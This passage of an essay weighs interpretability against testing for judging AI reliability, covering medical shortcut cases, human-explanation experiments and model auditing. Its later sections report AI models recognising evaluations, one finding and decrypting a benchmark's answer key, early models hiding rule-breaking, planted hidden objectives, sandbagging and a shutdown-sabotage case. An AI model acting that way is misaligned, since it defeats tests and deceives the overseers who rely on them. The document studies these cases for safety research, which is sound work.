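In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) objects that even a reliable system may not provide knowledge. A person who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief by luck. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a program that always reports no disease is right 98% of the time, though its output doesn't depend on anyone's health. Vandenburgh wants a belief to be "safe", meaning that it could not easily have been false. To check this, one considers similar situations in which the system would give the same output and asks whether that output would still be correct.

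This is a demand for robustness, and meeting it doesn't always require an explanation. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It receives x and an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1. It then calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When both numbers are 1, an explanation of its answer would list y as a contributing factor, which looks like a fault. But the model is always right, because z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1. A correct explanation can therefore suggest a fault when testing every possible input would show that there is none.

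### Can other methods serve the same ends?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want interpretability as a means to other goals. Beisbart and Räz (2022) report in *Philosophy of science at sea* that these include justifying a model's use, preventing discrimination and combining human judgment with the model's. Krishnan says people can define each of these goals without mentioning interpretability, so they should pursue them directly and use whatever works. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, can compare its model's error rates for different groups.

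Krishnan also doubts that a readable account of a network would give people the justification they want. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her article, she compares such an account to someone explaining their answer by describing how their neurons are firing. But she doesn't conclude that researchers should abandon interpretability. Sarkar argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems.

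Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability might be valuable in the way money is, as a means to many different ends. Money is most useful to people who don't yet know what they will need, and developers are often in that position. The bank can compare error rates between men and women because someone thought of sex as a possible source of bias. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that a system may have biases its designers never considered, and argues that interpretability is needed when nobody has managed to state the whole problem in advance. It argues that explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where people have studied and validated the system well enough in real use. Its examples include sorting post and avoiding collisions between aircraft.

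Krishnan's argument therefore works best for goals that people can write down and measure. If a hospital knows that a scanner's markings might mislead its model, it can cover the markings and test again. Interpretability has an advantage over such testing only if it helps the hospital find a problem nobody had thought to test for.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and testers draw n cases independently from the same population. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how bad the system could be, one looks for the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

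(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, since a system that bad would pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty. If hospitals used such a system on a million scans a year, that rate would mean 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

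The bound applies only to the average over the cases tested. If 1% of the 3,000 patients had asthma, only 30 tests were on asthma patients, and the failure rate in that group could still be as high as about 9.5%. The tests must also be independent. Three thousand scans of 300 patients might provide little more evidence than 300 tests, after which the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

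Distribution shift, in which a system meets cases unlike those it was tested on, is a more serious problem. Suppose tests put a system's failure rate at no more than 0.1%, but 2% of next year's patients are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, and the system gets all of them wrong. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2%, twenty times the limit, even though the original statistics were correct. Testers need either cases of the new kind or some reason to think the system will treat them like the old ones, because more tests of the old kind would not help. Understanding the system can supply such a reason, because a person who knows which features it uses can predict which changes will affect it.

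### Did understanding find the shortcuts?

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of images from one and 1% from the other. Guessing from the hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but only 0.815 on images from a third. A second network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray.

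The researchers found this fault through broader testing. They needed no explanation to see the lower score at the third hospital, though heat maps showing which parts of the image influenced the networks helped them work out the cause. But they could run that test only because they had labelled images from another hospital. A hospital with only its own records would have seen the score of 0.931.

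DeGrave and colleagues (2021) used both explanation and testing to study Covid-19 detectors, in work that Vandenburgh discusses. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and a model had learned to use differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Interpretation methods highlighted these irrelevant regions. The researchers then created images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them. Testing on images from new hospitals could have shown that the model was unreliable, but the researchers used the interpretation to decide which artificial images to make, and used those images to find out why the model was unreliable.

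The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is the best argument for understanding a system. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s trained several models on the same records. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The asthma problem turned up in a separate model made of readable rules, not through looking inside the network. One rule was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Doctors recognised the rule as dangerous, and the researchers decided against using the network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that the rules had not revealed.

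Even records from other hospitals would not have exposed this error if those hospitals also gave asthma patients prompt intensive care. A randomised trial that let the model decide who received care could have found it, but patients might have died. A readable model and medical knowledge revealed it without that risk. Readability did not require giving up accuracy either. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable additive model that scored 0.858 on the pneumonia data, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Their model also showed that a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients also received prompt care.

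### When a system recognises the test

The 3/n bound also depends on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't, because their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 without reading the software. They measured emissions on the road, where one car produced 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Broader testing was enough because the software couldn't detect that a car on the road was being tested.

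Language models can often recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives some evidence of unprompted recognition. When an automated auditor put Claude through invented scenarios, Claude remarked in about 13% of the transcripts that it might be in a test.

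A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would. If it recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests carry any information about how it behaves in ordinary use, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / [n(1 − q)]

With 3,000 tests and q at 90%, a clean record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the record is consistent with any failure rate. The 13% figure can't simply replace q in this formula, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down, or mention the possibility without changing its behaviour.

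Anthropic's researchers identified patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising artificial scenarios, and suppressed them while the model ran. In some of these experiments, the model misbehaved more often. Partial understanding had revealed something that ordinary testing had not. This did not prove that the model had been pretending, since interfering with a network can have side effects. More realistic tests could in principle have found the same behaviour, but testers would not have known whether the model recognised those tests as artificial too.

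*Eval Awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp Performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different consequence of test recognition. BrowseComp asks a model to find obscure facts on the web. On two of its 1,266 problems, Opus 4.6 guessed that the question came from a test, worked out which one, then found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. This count includes only successful attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model suspected a test. Anthropic found these cases by reading records of what the model wrote and did. Further runs of BrowseComp would have marked these answers correct, because the fault was in how the model reached them.

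### Guarantees that nobody has to read

Formal verification avoids the problem of sampling by proving that a network behaves correctly on every input of a given kind. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied it to 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units that either passed on their input or, if it was negative, replaced it with zero. In principle that gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check, but their program could rule out huge numbers of them at once.

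The researchers proved, for instance, that certain networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input on which one network broke a rule about when to continue advising a weak left turn. They could find this error without understanding the networks, and random testing might easily have missed it. The method does require people to write the rules, which was possible here because the inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody can write a similar rule for identifying which arrangements of pixels show pneumonia. The method also needs much more computation as networks grow.

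Understanding how a model works can reduce the computation needed to prove how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 proves exactly how accurate it is, without any understanding of how it works. This method is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁰ texts of just four words.

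A shorter proof uses what researchers know about how the model works. If the model attends much more strongly to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to, researchers can check those two steps instead of every list. The proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of anything it leaves out, so it usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the model achieves. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave a guarantee closer to the model's actual accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for all of them adding up instead of canceling out, and in a large model the total could make the guarantee worthless.

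The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, hopes to avoid this obstacle by accepting something weaker than proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Suppose two parts of a network are each active on one input in 100,000, and the network does something dangerous only when both are active. With no known link between the parts, the estimate is one dangerous input in 10 billion. Confirming that rate by testing would take 30 billion tests with no dangerous result. If somebody then discovers that the same kind of input activates both parts, the estimate has to rise. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument can therefore be wrong because nobody has noticed a connection.

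ARC doesn't require that people can read these explanations. A computer could use one to estimate how often a model will fail, or to raise an alarm when the model's good behaviour on a new input has a different cause from its good behaviour in training. That alarm would directly address distribution shift. The published evidence is mixed, though, and comes from small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the chances of outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity worked better than random testing, but searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output, and correcting the estimates for that search, worked better still.

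These projects complicate Schwartz's charge of bias. Their reasons for explaining what a network does have nothing to do with human comfort, and even explanations too long for anyone to read would be acceptable. If shorter proofs do require more mechanistic understanding, explanations could also help one machine verify another with less compute, so the wish for them isn't only a human weakness.

### Who checks the checker?

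AI systems can already inspect other AI systems, with limited success. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave an AI agent a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The agent could question the model and examine its internal features. It identified the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The researchers could measure these rates because they had planted the goal.

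Durán and Jongsma ask why people should believe a second program that explains a black box, since it may be just as opaque and may leave out whatever matters most. The worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with computational reliabilism. If a good record can justify belief in a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses, it can also justify belief in one that finds faults. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they suggest adding transparency to the reliability indicators.

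Durán and Formanek's theory has its own version of the problem. They require the methods that support a system's reliability to be reliable too, so a simulation can't gain credibility from, say, a faulty random-number generator. They admit they cannot say where this chain of requirements ends.

With formal proofs, people can do the final check themselves. The program that checks a proof can be much smaller than the one that finds it, small enough for specialists to read. Mathematicians use such checkers too. People still have to decide whether the property proved is the one they care about, and whether the mathematical model of the network matches the software that runs. They can't check an AI inspector by reading it in the same way. Developers can test it on planted faults, but the 3/n bound then applies to the inspector, and only for faults like those they thought to plant.

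A second inspector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two inspectors that each miss 5% of faults would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they always missed the same ones. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well miss the same faults, and copies of one model certainly can. To measure the overlap, people need a set of known faults that they have found or created without using the inspectors.

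## Whether explanations help people find errors

A person could provide a second check on an AI's answers, since people tend to make different mistakes from machines. Those who demand explanations expect them to make that person better at checking. For example, they expect a doctor who sees why a system gave its answer to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same AI advice with and without an explanation.

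### A transparent model and an overpriced apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which about 3,800 Americans estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. One version used two facts about each apartment, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. Another used eight facts. Some participants saw how the model calculated its estimate, while others saw only the estimate. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

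People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment, judging from the test statistics. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Neither version of the model accounted for this unusual combination, so both priced it far too high. People who could see the model's numbers corrected the price less than people who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used prices closer to the American average. The result was less clear for a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms.

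The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the price less, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference among those who saw the message. The harm was therefore avoidable. The message made people better at catching the mistake, but the formula did not do so in any of the four experiments.

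The formula did help the researchers find a weakness in advance, although it hindered people who were pricing apartments. The researchers could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that would fool it. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a dataset of Americans' incomes, a model trained on it and a tool for inspecting the model. The researchers had given the data flaws that occur in ordinary work. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at exactly 38, and the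 tool's chart showed the jump.

Four of the 11 questioned it. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Only one noticed that three of the job categories were the same category under different names. Even so, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important factors appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to put it into use. Of everyone surveyed, about two-thirds rated the model ready for deployment. In *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Kaur said she was particularly surprised that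 people invented stories to justify oddities in the data.

The type of tool made a difference. One displayed an additive model, the readable kind that Caruana and colleagues had built for pneumonia patients. The other, SHAP, produced post-hoc scores for a black box. People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately, found them less tiring and were more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. This favours intrinsically interpretable models, although some of the researchers had helped to build the additive tool. Using that tool did not make people more reluctant to deploy a suspect model.

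### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested AI explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

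Participants diagnosed two cases alone, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six more with the help of AI ratings. For three of these, the ratings came from an ordinary model, and for the other three they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the rating.

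| Model | Change in accuracy, rating only | Change in accuracy, rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That range includes both a slight further loss and a recovery of more than half the lost points. The study is good evidence that these heat maps do not fully protect clinicians from a biased model, but they may still provide a moderate benefit.

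The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heat map that highlighted a patient's bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. The clue was visible, but to use it a clinician had to notice that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia and conclude that the model's rating was worthless.

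### Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Many trials report only how often people were right, which is a poor measure of whether they catch mistakes. Suppose a decision has two options and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. If people follow correct advice with probability *f* and reject wrong advice with probability *r*, then

accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·r

In an invented example, an AI is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, people follow 80% of its correct advice and reject 50% of its wrong advice, so they are right in 77% of cases. If explanations make the AI more persuasive, people might follow 90% of the correct advice and reject only 30% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rises to 84%, but they miss 70% of the AI's mistakes instead of 50%. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if the AI is really right 90% of the time. But if distribution shift lowers the AI's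 accuracy to 50%, people are right in 60% of cases with explanations and 65% without.

Explanations add little even by the generous measure of overall accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People with AI advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that gain came from the advice. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with advice and an explanation would outscore a random person with advice alone about 52 or 53 times in 100.

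The effect was smaller in better studies. It was 0.28 standard deviations in studies that Haag judged to have a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those where he had some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own, whether it listed important factors, showed similar examples, or described what would have changed the answer.

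Results in medical imaging are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that explanations often increase clinicians' trust without making it more appropriate, although some of the studies it reviews found the opposite.

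Language models can now write fluent justifications for anything they recommend, which may make the problem worse. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a competition for health projects. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of these people were experts. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with written reasons.

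Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations without reasons improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons made people more compliant but did not improve their decisions. People became especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, including entries that an independent expert panel wanted to keep. The researchers think people relied on the reasons instead of checking for themselves. However, the study judged decisions only against the panel's opinion, and some of the projects the panel favoured may not deserve to succeed.

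*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which measures the two parts of the formula separately, has more encouraging results. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points when it gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. The explanations did not measurably reduce how much wrong advice people rejected. This is better than Lane and colleagues' result, but it does not show that explanations helped people reject more wrong advice.

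Explanations may also help people judge their own abilities. In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts who first learned how an AI generally made its predictions became better at judging how well they could do the task alone. They then handed tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. An explanation can therefore help a user who doesn't use it to spot a particular error.

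### Were the explanations too weak?

Two groups had already warned against relying on explanations in medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that a heat map shows which part of an image a model used but not which feature of that part mattered. Doctors have to guess the feature, and they tend to assume it is the one they would have looked for. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that a post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second model, so it can make doctors feel they understand the first model without telling them how it works. Both groups prefer thorough testing to a rule requiring an explanation for every prediction, though Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations can help developers examine a system as a whole.

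One reply is that these trials tested bad explanations. Rudin objects that post-hoc methods may misdescribe the model, and nobody should expect a misleading description to expose errors. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that lasting trust needs explanations that are faithful to the model's logic, and that diffuse heat maps can hide its failures. GPT-4's written reasons may have the same flaw, since nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached its recommendation.

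This reply fails for the apartment experiments, because the explanation there was the model itself, a two-fact formula, and so could not have been more faithful. The additive model in Kaur and colleagues' study was also fully visible to its users. Even a faithful explanation can leave people worse at noticing errors, or willing to deploy a model they have doubts about.

Whether an explanation makes the answer easier to check seems to matter more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations made little difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer in easy mazes, but in hard mazes a highlighted route reduced this overreliance, because following the route takes much less effort than solving the maze.

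This may explain an otherwise puzzling success of heat maps. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes experiments in which factory workers inspected electronic products and radiologists looked for lesions on chest X-rays. Adding heat maps to the AI's verdict raised balanced accuracy, which weights faulty and sound cases equally, by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. A worker who sees colour over a scratch can look at the scratch, whereas a clinician in Jabbour and colleagues' study who saw colour over a bone had nothing there to check and had to reason about the model.

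The heat map helped in the factory by showing people where to look. A map drawn by another program would have helped just as much if it had marked the right place. To catch errors in single cases, a user may need evidence about the case rather than an explanation of the model, and that evidence is much easier to supply.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Developers can spend days examining a model rather than minutes on a single case. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such specialists can find a fault that somebody else has planted. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where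 it doesn't belong. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of those flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to the goal.

Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training documents, testing the model with unusual prompts, and examining features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into more readable parts.

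The result shows that specialists with full access can find a hidden goal, but it is limited evidence about interpretability because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data. The game doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. A team that finds a document about reward models and chocolate has learned what the model was taught without reading any of its internal activity. Such a document exists only because the researchers wrote it, and a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave no similar evidence in the data.

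Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (such as secret loyalty to a country) that it would not reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially those that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's investigations, so the agent, like the people pricing apartments, could have the relevant information and fail to use it.

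Questioning has limits as well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a game in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, even with questioning and interpretability methods. Tests of behaviour failed because a strong model can convincingly imitate a weak one. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

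### Features against simple probes

When developers already know what they are looking for, they can use a much simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe takes the list of numbers x that describes a model's activity at one point and turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe then gives the probability that a new request is harmful. A probe can instead use a few of the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from x. If those features capture the concepts the model uses, this probe should be more accurate on unfamiliar data, because it is less likely to learn patterns that hold only in the training examples.

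Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of requests, including attempts to trick the model. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a handful of sparse autoencoder features could match them on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compares the methods on more than 100 datasets. Probes that used these features sometimes did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a toolkit of simpler methods gave no consistent advantage, even when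 there were few labelled examples or some labels were wrong.

An ordinary probe explains very little. It can show that a model's activity distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not how the model makes that distinction or uses it. Even so, *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses such probes to help detect misuse in the public version of Gemini, and that they cost far less to run than a second language model that reads every conversation. Through testing, the researchers also found that probes trained on short texts worked badly on long ones, and they had to redesign the probes.

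These comparisons may be unfair to features, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that features are useful when nobody knows what to look for. That would also answer Krishnan, since a list of active features might reveal a bias nobody had thought to build a probe for.

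Anthropic's safety reports come closest to this exploratory use. Its researchers had already used internal patterns to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then seemed to hide that they had. The model's writing did not always show whether it was being deceptive, but features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in those episodes. Anthropic took this as evidence of deception. Here the features helped to interpret behaviour that people had already noticed. The evidence also depends on accurate labels, and a feature labelled "concealment" may also respond to stories about concealment.

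### What interpretability should aim for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the auditing game as a reason for optimism. He wants a test for AI, like a medical scan, that would very likely reveal whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or has another serious flaw. Developers would train a model by other means and use the scan as an independent check, much as they hold back test data. He sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, but fears that very powerful AI might arrive before the tools are ready.

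The evidence since then does not suggest that such a scan is close. Specialists have used interpretability to find planted faults, but a scan would have to find faults that nobody planted, and find them reliably enough for a clean result to be reassuring. The sandbagging game shows that investigators can miss a fault even when they know what kind to expect.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott draw a much more negative conclusion. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they say that years of effort have produced few practical results, and cite Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders. They compare neural networks with weather systems and brains, whose behaviour people rarely predict by tracing each part. They doubt that anyone could compress the workings of a model, which can take up a terabyte, into an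 explanation a person could grasp without losing what matters. They recommend working from the top down instead, by finding patterns across a model's whole activity that correspond to properties such as honesty.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from compression is a sound objection to explaining an entire model, but an explanation can reveal a fault without covering everything. The rule that exposed the danger to asthma patients fits on one line, though it is hard to know which rule to look for. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote before the 2026 studies that found individual neurons easier to read than most researchers had believed. Those studies weaken the claim that the parts of a network are illegible, but they don't show whether reading the parts helps anyone find a fault sooner.

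Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind reported the negative results, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach, including interpretability, is likely to give high confidence that an advanced model is safe. He still wants interpretability as one of several defences, because it may fail in different circumstances from behavioural tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, moves away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It recommends that researchers start with a real safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

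Sometimes the simplest method is to find an explanation in ordinary words and test it by changing the prompt, without looking inside the model. When one group reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, some people took this as a sign that the model wanted to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was trying to finish its assigned task and was unsure which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped.

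## Whether science and mathematics need results that people understand

Developers want explanations to help them find faults, but scientists may want them even from a system without faults. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle collision, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. They think scientists would still want to understand how it made its predictions. Since the oracle is never wrong, whether that wish is reasonable depends on what science is for.

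### A by-product or an aim

The philosopher Carl Hempel developed the account of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues apply to neural networks, in which explaining something means deducing it from laws. Krenn and colleagues report that he regarded understanding as a subjective, psychological by-product of scientific work, with no place in the philosophy of science. For him, a valid deduction from true laws explains an eclipse whether or not anyone feels they understand it. The philosopher J. D. Trout added in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign of truth, because hindsight and overconfidence can also produce it. The data scientists who felt they understood charts of flawed data are an example.

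In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks answer that understanding is an ability, which people can have or lack regardless of whether they feel they understand. They consider a theory intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without exact calculations, and a phenomenon understandable if there is an intelligible theory of it. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules. Someone who grasps it can tell that heating a gas in a closed container raises the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. An examiner can check this ability by asking what happens to the pressure if the container shrinks.

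The ability is useful in research because it lets a physicist choose which of many calculations to run, or notice that a computer's answer must be wrong. But a machine could have it too. De Regt and Dieks give a good reason to reject Hempel's view that understanding is only a feeling, but their criteria don't show that only humans can understand.

### Can a machine understand if it cannot teach?

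Krenn and colleagues describe three roles for computers in science. In the first, a computer acts as a microscope, showing researchers what experiments cannot yet show. For example, simulations of the virus that causes Covid-19 revealed unexpected functions of the sugars that coat its spike protein. In the second, a computer acts as a muse. When researchers computed the structure of ammonia under high pressure, they expected NH₃ but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised a process familiar from the chemistry of acids, and chemists can now use the idea without running a simulation.

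People do the understanding in both of these roles, whereas in the third the computer itself would be an "agent of understanding". Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in the literature or in the replies of the dozens of scientists they surveyed.

They suggest two ways to recognise such a machine. The first, following de Regt and Dieks, is that the machine can see the consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. In their proposed test, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has understood the theory.

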